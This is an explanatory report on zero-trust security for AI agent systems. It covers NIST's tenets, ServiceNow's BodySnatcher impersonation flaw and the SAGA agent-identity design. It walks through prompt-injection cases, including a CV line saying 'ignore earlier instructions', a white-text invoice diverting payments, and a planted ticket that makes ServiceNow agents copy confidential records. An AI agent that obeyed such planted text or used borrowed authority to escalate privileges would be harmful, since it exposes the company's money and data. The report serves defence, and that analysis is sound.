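# Zero-trust security for multi-agent enterprise systems

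## What zero trust means, and why agents strain it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every request for access, regardless of where the user, device or program making it is on the network or whether it passed an earlier check. The approach developed over roughly two decades, mostly for employees, laptops and conventional software. Companies are now trying to apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages and divide a task among themselves. Such a system takes in text from strangers, holds credentials and passes work between agents, often with nobody watching.

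### The end of the trusted internal network

Companies used to separate their internal networks from the outside with a firewall, and anyone inside could reach much of what the company had. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this arrangement to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded entrance, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move around freely. It worked well enough while all the staff worked in company buildings. Then people began to work from home and from hotels, on phones as well as laptops, and companies moved applications to cloud services, so many users and applications were no longer behind the firewall. The firewall also did nothing to stop an intruder who had already got in. An attacker with one stolen password could move from machine to machine across the internal network, which security specialists call lateral movement.

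Doubts about perimeter security are older than the name "zero trust". In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) trace them to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its network location. John Kindervag later coined the term at the research firm Forrester. Google began to rethink how its staff reach internal applications after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion in 2009, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the resulting framework.

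That framework was Google's BeyondCorp, which Ward and Beyer describe from inside the company. It took privileges away from the internal network. A laptop in a Google office joined a network with scarcely more rights than public Wi-Fi, and Google exposed its applications to the public internet through a gateway called the access proxy. Access depended on both the device and the person. Each company laptop carried a certificate tied to an entry in a device inventory. A database linked to personnel records held each employee's role, and a sign-on system issued short-lived tokens to people who had proved their identity.

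### Seven tenets, and the path of one request

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the document by Rose and colleagues as Special Publication 800-207, and it remains the usual reference for the general design. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with least privilege, on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs. In plainer words than the original, the seven tenets are these:

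1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, and a place on the company's own network earns no trust.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy governs access. It takes account of identity and the state of the device, and perhaps of past behaviour or the time of day.
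5. The company monitors the condition of all the devices and software it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they?) come before access, and both can come again during the session.
7. The company collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call this an ideal, and accept that an organisation may not reach all of it.

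In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Ward and Beyer use other names for these components, but they illustrate both with the example of a Google engineer on airport Wi-Fi who opens the application in which colleagues review source code. The request goes to the access proxy, which is the enforcement point, and the laptop presents its certificate. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it redirects the engineer to the sign-on system, which checks a primary credential and a second factor and sends the engineer back with a token. The proxy then has evidence about both the laptop and the engineer.

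A component called the Access Control Engine then decides whether to allow the request. It checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have high enough trust levels. The proxy forwards the request to the application only if every check passes. The engine repeats these checks on every request, so a laptop that has missed a security update can lose access partway through the workday. In the NIST version, the decision point has two parts, a policy engine that evaluates the evidence and a policy administrator that opens the connection and can close it after a time-out or a security alert.

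An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it. Rose and colleagues illustrate this with an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the gate area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Much of zero-trust design consists of shrinking this zone by moving the enforcement point closer to the resource it protects.

Even a very small zone may not stop an attacker who uses stolen access, and this limit matters a great deal for agents. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a real human-resources employee's credentials and laptop may still be able to open the employee database, because that employee is allowed to. The design keeps the attacker out of everything else. Zero trust is mostly a way to shrink what security engineers call the blast radius, which is everything a compromised actor can reach.

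### A purchasing system made of agents

A manufacturer might hand its purchasing to four agents. An intake agent reads suppliers' emails and pulls out invoices, price changes and bank details. An analyst agent compares these with the contracts and past orders in the company's database and recommends what to pay. A payment agent can move money through the company's bank. An orchestrator agent directs the other three by splitting each task and assigning them the parts. When a finance manager tells the orchestrator to settle the invoices that are due, it works out the steps itself.

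Each agent acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers those tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, and that its own directory listed over 950 MCP servers. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find and message one another. In the purchasing system, the intake agent might send its summaries to the analyst over A2A, while the payment agent reaches the bank through an MCP server.

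An agent that reads email from strangers is exposed to prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

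SQL injection is a similar-looking flaw in websites, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes what a visitor typed. Language models have no such separation. A model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), regardless of who wrote the text. Developers can train it to give some passages priority or mark others as data, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks there may never be a complete cure, so designers should focus on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do.

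One such safeguard, which David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In purchasing, this means the intake agent should have no tool that the company would not let a stranger use, and certainly not the payment tool. The rule is good, but it is harder to apply to the analyst, which reads only what the intake agent wrote about an email and never the email itself. Unless the low privilege carries over to that text, the stranger's words will look to the analyst as if a colleague wrote them.

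Credentials also travel through the system. Agents commonly prove their rights with a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The authorisation rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) require an MCP server to check that a token was meant for that server, so a token for the mailbox can't open the bank connection. This check doesn't stop a thief who has copied the right token. Sender-constrained tokens aim to stop this misuse by working only for the program that received them.

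A valid token also doesn't necessarily show on whose behalf an agent is acting. When the finance manager instructs the orchestrator and the orchestrator instructs the payment agent, authority passes down a delegation chain. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that in today's deployments, agents identify themselves with a fixed name and secret, their messages to one another carry no user identity, and the tools at the end of the chain sometimes accept a shared token with broad access. The manager has authenticated to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator to the payment agent, but nothing connects the manager to the transfer. Letting the agents use her login would not help much because, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, the log would then show activity on her account but not whether she or an agent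 had acted. Better designs give each program its own cryptographic identity, called a workload identity, and narrow the authority at each step, which is called attenuation.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

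Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not state which it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output. The trick would fail because the user had no capability for the billing file.

A payment agent with general access to the bank account is in the compiler's position. Following Hardy, the company could give it permission, for each invoice, to pay only one sum to one account. That would help considerably, but something still has to fill in the account number. If a model does so after reading a supplier's email, the permitted account could still be a thief's. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The confusion that Hardy could engineer out of a compiler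 remains a risk in the model. Systems built around agents can also have the older, curable kind of confusion. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of MCP servers that stand between agents and an outside service, where a malicious client can exploit stored consent to obtain an authorisation code that the user never properly approved.

### Where the threats enter

Five kinds of threat have their own ways into the purchasing system.

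| Threat | Where it enters | What the system trusts without a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | A message reaches the payment agent under the orchestrator's name, or a request reaches the orchestrator under the manager's | The sender's claim about who it is |
| Contamination: malicious instructions or corrupted data pass from one agent to another | A supplier's email plants an instruction in the intake agent's input, and the agent's summary carries it to the analyst | Text from another agent in the same company |
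| Privilege escalation: an agent acts beyond the permissions its task requires | The intake agent, which cannot pay anyone, gets the payment agent to pay | The idea that a request from inside must be legitimate |
| Agent-written code | The analyst writes a script to reconcile two ledgers and runs it with its own database credentials | Commands that no person has read |
| Third-party tools and models | An outside firm's currency converter changes for the worse in an update, or the model contains a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears | The supplier, in the absence of provenance (a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from) |

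One attack can use several of these. Suppose a fraudster poses as a real supplier and sends an invoice with an extra line in white type, which says that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already confirmed the new account. The intake agent's summary reports a confirmed change of account. The analyst finds that the amount matches the contract, and the orchestrator assigns the payment. The payment agent then presents a genuine token, meant for the bank's server, and requests a sum within its limit. A policy decision point that checks identity, token, device and amount will find nothing wrong, so the payment will go through.

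### Three assumptions that agents break

Rose and colleagues include applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that request access under zero trust. Their 2020 document also discusses AI agents that administer security. It warns that an attacker might steal such an agent's credentials or trick it into a task the attacker has no right to perform, and that the agent may face a weaker login than a person would. They described the mechanism correctly, though they were considering only a small class of administrative programs. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey, reports that the field still lacked a comprehensive zero-trust framework for systems of several language models, despite many separate defences based on similar principles. The difficulty is that zero trust relies on three assumptions that hold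 reasonably well for staff and conventional software but less well for agents.

**A verified identity is better evidence of intent for a person than for an agent.** When the Google engineer passes every check, the company can be fairly confident about what the engineer will do next, because most engineers mean their employer no harm and the dishonest ones risk their jobs. The payment agent can pass every check while acting on a sentence that a fraudster wrote. In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, the chief information officer of Cato Networks, a security vendor, argues that a successful login shows only that the company recognises the agent, not whether its next action is sound.

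Fraudulent invoices fooled people in accounts departments long before agents existed, and the NIST document already acknowledges that a valid account remains dangerous when an attacker controls it. It offers a partial defence in the form of a decision point that compares each request with the subject's usual behaviour and refuses unusual ones. That might catch a payment agent that suddenly empties the account, but it would probably miss one diverted invoice of ordinary size, since real suppliers do change banks. A fixed rule would work better here, such as blocking payments to a new account until someone has telephoned the supplier on a number already on file. Such a rule doesn't depend on working out what the model "intended", but someone must have foreseen the attack to write it.

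**The steps of a task are known in advance.** Least privilege requires a list of what the task needs, and Google could draw up such lists by observation. Ward and Beyer report that before Google moved employees to the unprivileged network, it ran a simulator on their machines and looked for people whose traffic had been more than 99.9% permissible for 30 days in a row. At 99.99% it switched on blocking, then waited for another 30 days without trouble. This method works only if next month's work resembles last month's. A conventional service account, the login that one program uses to reach another, meets that condition even better than a person does, because it runs the same code every time.

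An agent chooses its steps as it works. To settle the week's invoices, the analyst may need only the contracts database, or it may look up a shipping record, write a script, or ask the intake agent to query a supplier. If the company grants only the permissions last week's run used, the agent will fail on the first unusual invoice, but granting everything that might be useful violates least privilege. For routine work such as purchasing, a decent compromise is to limit each role to a tight, fixed set of permissions and send exceptions to a person. This compromise works less well as tasks become more open-ended, and open-ended tasks are a large part of the reason for using agents.

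Actions that are fine for each agent alone can also be destructive in combination. Chris Webber of Teleport, a company that sells access controls for agents, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026) and says companies need limits on what groups of agents may do. For example, if the analyst may read suppliers' bank details and the intake agent may send email, together they can leak those details without breaking any rule about either agent on its own.

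**Zero-trust practice relies on people having time to review what happens.** The policy decision point is software and can keep pace with an agent, but the people who investigate alerts and approve sensitive requests cannot. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security firm Appgate says manual intervention may come too late to prevent data theft. His company is developing a switch that automatically quarantines an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. For critical systems, he would still allow a person in the loop, because a false alarm could shut down something important.

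Raconteur's *Zero trust for humans* cites a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals by Netskope, another security vendor. Only 9% of organisations could stop a harmful agent action before it was complete. A further 24% could block some actions, 35% would find out from the logs afterwards, and 32% had no view of their agents' actions. Netskope has a commercial interest in alarming results and the answers are self-reported, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But even if three times as many organisations could stop harmful actions in time, most still could not count on stopping a bad payment before the bank sent it.

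Making an agent wait for approval restores the time for human review, but too many requests can make that review ineffective. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people start to click "approve" without reading. A finance manager who has to confirm two hundred payments in a day will presumably confirm the fraudulent one along with the rest. If she sees only the three that go to new bank accounts, there is a fair chance she will call to check them.

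## ServiceNow: impersonating an employee to a company's agents

An approval from the finance manager protects a company only if she gave it. ServiceNow is a cloud platform that large companies use to run IT support, human resources and customer service. Until a fix in October 2025, an outsider could give orders to a company's ServiceNow agents in the name of any employee whose email address they knew. Aaron Costello found the flaw while leading security research at AppOmni, which sells security for online business software. AppOmni called it BodySnatcher, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

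Costello reported a separate weakness on the same platform, in which text written by an ordinary user led one agent to recruit a more powerful one. ServiceNow fixed the first problem and described the second as intended behaviour.

### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow had a chatbot called Virtual Agent before it had AI agents. It follows fixed workflows for jobs such as resetting a password, and employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. AppOmni explains that the platform therefore has to establish which outside program is sending a message and which employee wrote it. The program identifies itself with a secret, and a feature called auto-linking then matches the person on the chat service to a ServiceNow account.

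When ServiceNow opened the chatbot to AI agents, it added connections that handled both checks badly. They came with the same fixed secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any company where the connections were active. The sender then needed only an employee's email address. The platform linked the sender to the matching account without a password or second factor, and treated the rest of the conversation as that employee's.

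Linking by email is easier to defend when only Slack can hold the secret, because Slack has presumably logged the employee in and can report the right address. The design relies on the outside program to identify its users accurately, and ServiceNow no longer had reason to rely on that once every customer had the same secret. Costello supposes that the company wanted to make things seamless for users.

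### From a false name to an administrator's account

The flaw was critical because it gave attackers access to agents. Impersonation alone did fairly little damage. According to AppOmni, it let an attacker at most send a message to human support staff under an employee's name, and the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control.

ServiceNow had built an internal route through which outside agents could call ServiceNow's agents, and messages from the chatbot connections could reach it too. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the caller had the right permissions. Costello writes that people generally believed someone first had to deploy the agent to a suitable chat channel. ServiceNow also supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table of the company's database. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create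 a new user and make that user an administrator. He then logged in to the new account.

The agent's record-creating tool ran in supervised mode, which requires a person to confirm each action, so the agent did ask for approval. Costello never saw these requests, but he could answer them anyway because an approval required no stronger proof of identity than the original order. How well this kind of human check works depends on how well the platform can verify who is approving.

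AppOmni also argues that mandatory single sign-on (one company-wide login for all applications) would not have contained the attack. An attacker with administrator privileges could have told the agent to create another way in, or could have done the damage through the agent without logging in.

In the description reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, ServiceNow says that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. This matches AppOmni's account of the outcome but leaves out the shared secret and the email address. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and classified it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits the example agent, which was far too powerful to be given to every customer by default. It fits the first half of the attack, the impersonation, less well, because reducing the agents' privileges alone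 would not have stopped outsiders from giving them orders as employees.

The flaw affected two products. AppOmni lists these versions:

| Product | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), differs slightly and starts the affected range of the first product at 5.0.26.

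AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts by changing the credentials and removing the example agent. It also supplied updates to customers who run the software themselves. The public record appeared on 12 January 2026. Until then, The Stack reports, ServiceNow kept its short advisory behind a customer portal. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave self-hosted customers time to update.

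Nobody has reported a victim. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* quotes the company as saying it has no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA's 14 January 2026 entry in the MITRE record lists exploitation as "none". This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the logs would have recorded an impostor's actions under a real employee's name. A different ServiceNow flaw, which the company patched in June 2026, appears to have led to attacks on customers, according to SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*.

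### Agents that recruit other agents

Costello's other finding did not depend on a false identity. ServiceNow's agents can call on one another when one cannot finish a task alone. The default settings met all three conditions that AppOmni lists for this: the language model had to support discovery of other agents, the agents had to be on the same team, and each had to be labelled "discoverable". Publishing agents to the same chat assistant put them on the same team and made them discoverable, often without the customer noticing.

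For his test, Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, with the help of other agents if necessary.

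When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it followed the planted text and enlisted the second agent, which copied the confidential material into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through stored data that someone else later asks it to process. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

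Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, which is ServiceNow's default. The second agent had more powerful tools than the first, but not a more privileged account. Together, the agents gave the ordinary user the administrator's authority and a way to use it.

All of this comes from AppOmni, which sells a product that blocks such attacks on ServiceNow agents. It launched the product in the same month that the press covered the finding (AppOmni, 2025). *AI Agents*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, found no third-party testing of these agents and classes AppOmni's work as risk research rather than an incident. But ServiceNow did not dispute that the attack worked.

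### Was it intended behaviour?

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). The individual parts do work as intended. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, access control lists name the roles allowed to start an agent but do not limit what the agent can do afterwards. By default, the agent takes on the identity of whoever started it. If it calls a second agent, the platform checks whether the first agent's current identity is allowed to make the call.

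In Costello's test, the administrator was allowed to start the first agent, which then ran as the administrator and so was allowed to start the second. Every check worked as designed, but none tested who had written the instruction. As a result, an ordinary user read a ticket that the platform's own rules barred them from reading, which ServiceNow presumably did not intend. The failure is the same kind as in Hardy's compiler example, because the agents used the administrator's authority to carry out a request from someone who lacked it.

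Some useful cooperation between agents does not require the open-ended discovery that the defaults allow. ServiceNow gives the example of a password reset in which one agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A company can name those four agents in advance, so they don't need to discover one another.

ServiceNow is also more careful with outside agents. In ServiceNow's *Microsoft Teams channel management AI agent*, the setting that lets third-party agents use this agent is off by default. If that is typical, ServiceNow granted trust among internal agents automatically but asked customers to opt in to trust between its agents and outside ones. That would be close to the castle-and-moat thinking that zero trust was meant to replace.

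ServiceNow partly concedes the point with its newer controls. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes a release in which customers must specify who can discover and use an agent before they can finish setting it up. Another control, role masking, restricts an agent to a chosen subset of the roles held by the person who started it. According to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, agents without this control inherit all of that person's roles, which may increase the risk of privilege escalation.

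Role masking would probably have stopped the agents from handing out the administrator role. It might well not have stopped them from copying the ticket, because an agent that reads and updates tickets needs a role that allows both. Customers can also turn role masking off. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, administrators with sufficient rights can allow an agent all roles, though the company advises against it.

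### The seven tenets applied to both flaws

The tenets that Rose and colleagues set out for NIST would have affected the two attacks quite differently.

1. **Treat every service as a resource to protect.** A company that did this for agents would have listed the example agent, seen what it could do and switched it off if nobody needed it. This would have made BodySnatcher much less harmful, though the impersonation would still have worked. It would not have stopped the ticket attack if the company had a real use for both agents.

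2. **Protect all communication, and give no trust for network location.** Encryption would not have stopped either attack. The rule about location would have helped against the ticket attack only if ServiceNow had extended it from networks to teams of agents, which goes beyond the tenet's wording.

3. **Grant access to one resource, for one session, with least privilege.** Applied strictly, this would have stopped the ticket attack. The administrator wanted one ticket categorised, and permission for that ticket alone would not have opened the confidential one. Against BodySnatcher it would have limited the damage, since the example agent could not have written to every table. The impostor could still have done whatever the employee's narrower permissions allowed.

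4. **Use a dynamic policy.** A policy that considered the device might have refused an administrator's order from an unknown machine. However, a message relayed by a chat service arrives from that service's servers, so ServiceNow might have had no evidence about the employee's laptop. In the ticket attack the administrator's session was genuine, and only a check on the agents' behaviour could have raised an alarm.

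5. **Monitor the condition of devices and software.** This would have helped self-hosted customers find and update vulnerable versions once a fix existed. Before that they could do little. "Your hands, for the most part, are quite tied," Costello told The Stack. The ticket attack involved no faulty version to find, although a review of settings would have shown which agents could call each other.

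6. **Authenticate and authorise before access.** This would have stopped BodySnatcher at the first step, because an email address identifies an account without proving who is using it. It would have made no difference to the ticket attack, in which the administrator was who she claimed to be and had permission for every action.

7. **Collect information and use it to improve the policy.** Logs could have exposed either attack afterwards. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, which would reveal that a request to categorise a ticket had led to the copying of another. To prevent the harm, the comparison would have to happen before the tool ran.

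### What the fixes would still miss

The obvious remedy for BodySnatcher is to require a second factor when the platform links a chat user to an account. AppOmni says this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage, even with the secret exposed. ServiceNow lets customers require a second factor, but changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. A check at linking also does little to verify later messages if someone takes over the employee's chat account. It would be sensible for the platform to ask for fresh proof of identity when a user orders an agent to create an administrator, and again when the agent seeks approval.

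The proposed system SAGA uses cryptographic identities to control contact between agents. These identities can prove which program sent a message, but the platform still needs evidence about the person behind it. A NIST project on agent identity is also concerned with the link between agents and the people behind them.

Turning off discovery by default would have stopped the ticket attack as Costello demonstrated it, since the categorising agent needed another agent's help to copy the text. That protection would end once someone connected the two agents for a legitimate reason. AppOmni recommends small teams, each limited to the agents that one task needs, but accepts that a successful injection could still use any tools the team has. SEAgent, a defence against confused-deputy attacks, is meant to prevent that misuse.

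AppOmni also advises customers to put any tool that changes records or sends email into supervised mode, and says the recruiting attacks worked only when tools ran without supervision. Supervision should help more here than it did with BodySnatcher, because the request for approval would reach the real administrator. She would still have to notice that the agent was requesting approval to rewrite the description of a ticket she had asked it to categorise.

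## SAGA: controlling which agents may contact one another

SAGA, a security architecture designed at Northeastern University, makes every agent prove its identity with cryptographic keys, whereas ServiceNow's chatbot connections accepted an email address as proof. It also lets an agent's owner decide which other agents may contact it. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe the design and test a working version in *SAGA*, which they presented at NDSS, a network security conference, in 2026. They had in mind agents on personal devices with different owners, such as two calendar agents arranging a meeting, but the same method can control contact between one company's agents.

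The A2A standard already lets agents find one another. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, and others connect to it over an encrypted link with ordinary web authentication. Syros and colleagues argue that A2A cannot enforce rules about who may contact whom. SAGA adds this enforcement and works alongside A2A. According to the conference slides by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026), SAGA can sign agent cards and carry A2A messages inside its own secure channel.

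### The Provider and the contact policy

A central service called the Provider keeps separate registers of users and agents. It also stores each agent's contact policy, a list of rules written by the agent's owner. Each rule has a pattern that matches other agents' names, and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys a matching agent may collect. An agent needs one of these keys to start contact. If several rules match, the most specific one applies, and if none match, the Provider refuses the request.

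The Provider only introduces the two agents. They then communicate directly, and the contacted agent rejects any request without a valid token. In NIST's terms, the Provider is the policy decision point, and the contacted agent does much of the enforcement.

### One contact, step by step

Suppose the payment agent in the purchasing system needs the analyst to confirm which bank account is on file for a supplier. The payment agent starts the contact and the analyst receives it.

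1. An employee in charge of purchasing registers as a user. An outside identity service confirms that this is a real person, and a certificate authority, which vouches for keys, certifies the employee's public key.
2. The employee registers the agents and creates several pairs of keys for each, with a public and a secret half in every pair. One pair secures connections, a second serves for long-term access control, and a whole batch of pairs is for single use. The employee signs the public halves and the agent's network address. The Provider checks the signatures and adds its own to the agent's record. The secret halves stay with the agent.
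3. The payment agent asks the Provider for the analyst. The Provider checks the analyst's contact policy and the payment agent's remaining budget, deducts one from the budget, and returns the analyst's address and public keys with a single one-time key.
4. The payment agent verifies the employee's signatures on this material. It then opens an encrypted connection to the analyst, and each agent proves that it holds the secret key for its certificate.
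5. The payment agent presents its own record, with the Provider's signature, and the one-time key. If everything checks out, both agents compute the same secret key without ever sending it.
6. The analyst creates an access control token, encrypts it with the shared key and sends it over. The token contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests, and the payment agent's public access-control key. The payment agent attaches the token to each request, and the analyst checks the sender, the time and the count.

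Step 5 relies on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both agents know a large prime number p and a second number g. The payment agent has a long-term secret x and publishes gˣ mod p, the remainder after dividing gˣ by p. The analyst has a one-time secret y and has published gʸ mod p. The payment agent raises the analyst's public number to the power x, the analyst raises the payment agent's to the power y, and both arrive at gˣʸ mod p. With the toy values p = 23, g = 5, x = 4 and y = 3, the public numbers are 4 and 10, and both agents get 18. At realistic sizes, an eavesdropper who sees both public numbers cannot feasibly work out the shared one. SAGA's software uses a variant based on elliptic curves.

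The resulting token is sender-constrained and lasts for one task at most, but it doesn't describe the task or identify the person who requested it. Designs that narrow authority along a delegation chain try to add this information.

### An impostor poses as the payment agent

An outsider's program might claim to be the payment agent and ask the analyst for suppliers' bank details. The program may well have a copy of the payment agent's record with the Provider's genuine signature, because the payment agent shows that record to every agent it contacts. But the signature covers the payment agent's certificate, address and public keys, and the impostor can only prove that it holds its own secret key. The analyst therefore sees that the record and the connection belong to different agents, and refuses the request. A stolen token fails for much the same reason.

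The impostor could instead set up a false payment agent and wait for the orchestrator's instructions. This should also fail, because the orchestrator gets the real agent's address, signed by the employee, from the Provider and checks the certificate of any agent that responds there.

A loosely written policy is easier to exploit. An agent's full name consists of its owner's email address and a label the owner picks. One example rule in the SAGA paper admits any agent labelled as an email agent from a given company's domain. If the analyst's policy did the same for payment agents, an employee in another department could register a "payment agent" under their own account and obtain a valid token. SAGA would identify the agent's owner, which might deter some people, but it is safer for the policy to specify the one payment agent by its full name.

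These protections depend on assumptions that a company would have to make true. Syros and colleagues assume that nobody steals a user's login or an agent's secret keys. SAGA cannot distinguish a program that has the payment agent's keys from the payment agent itself, so the program would have the same rights and limits. Syros and colleagues also assume that every agent has a public network address, which few companies would want for a program that can move money.

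### Eight attacks and a set of proofs

To test the software, Syros and colleagues built eight hostile agents.

| What the hostile agent did | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Connected without a valid certificate | The encrypted connection failed |
| Connected without a one-time key or token | The receiving agent ended the session |
| Presented an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent closed the connection |
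| Presented another agent's signed record | The signature check failed |
| Presented a token issued to another agent | The receiving agent noticed the mismatch and closed the connection |
| Asked to contact an agent whose policy excluded it | The Provider withheld the one-time key |
| Tried to register copies of itself | It could not pass the check for a human user |
| Used a valid token of its own | The receiving agent accepted its requests until the token ran out |

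The first seven results show that the software performs the checks in the design. They are weaker evidence about attacks nobody anticipated, because each of those agents broke a rule the designers had already written a check for.

The 2026 slides report that the team modelled the protocol in two verification tools, ProVerif and Verifpal, with an attacker who can intercept any message and compose new ones but can't break the cryptography. The formal proofs cover authentication of registration and communication, and secrecy of communication, but not what a language model does with a message once it arrives.

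The slides count all eight attacks as mitigated, but that is a generous description of the last one, because the token limits the amount of abuse without preventing it.

### What a short-lived token costs

When a token runs out, the agent has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key. For m requests, with tokens that allow Q requests each, Syros and colleagues calculate the added time as

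(R + C) × ⌈m / Q⌉

where R is the round trip to the Provider, C is the time for the cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. They measured C at 7 milliseconds. If R is 158 milliseconds, each renewal takes 165. A hundred requests then cost an extra 16.5 seconds when every request needs its own token, 1.65 seconds at ten requests per token, and 0.165 seconds when one token covers them all.

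The team also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, file a joint expense report and write a blog post. For the timings, they assumed that one agent was in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider in the western United States, with ten requests per token. The agents completed all three jobs, and SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each. That was just under 0.6% of the time for the expense report, the quickest job at about 28 seconds, and about 0.05% for the blog post, which took six minutes. (The paper's text gives the first percentage for the meeting, but the timings fit the expense report.) These shares are small partly because the language models were slow, and they will grow as models get faster.

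A larger Q saves time but gives a hijacked agent more requests before it must ask for a new key. The agent can keep getting new keys until its budget runs out, so a budget of 15 keys at ten requests per token allows up to 150 requests if nobody intervenes. The owner of the receiving agent can cut off new keys by changing the contact policy. Syros and colleagues write that this also ends the use of existing tokens, but the checks they list for the receiving agent don't include rechecking the policy. A blocked agent could probably use up the token it already holds, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short.

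For a payment agent, the number of requests is a poor measure of harm because one request can move a large sum. It makes sense to set Q very low for such an agent, since an extra sixth of a second per payment hardly matters, but the bank's tool would still have to limit amounts and accounts. Calendar agents that exchange dozens of messages can reasonably have longer-lived tokens.

Token lifetime also affects how many agents one Provider can serve. The slides cover lifetimes from one minute to 24 hours and give an estimated capacity of about 270 million agents, with the registers divided among seven groups of servers.

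### When the Provider itself is compromised

SAGA's threat model allows for a Provider that tries to learn from the traffic it sees, but assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom also worked on SAGA, drop this assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They split the Provider into a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that applies the policies, and a database. They then carry out 16 successful attacks, seven from the protocol manager, two from the engine and seven from the database.

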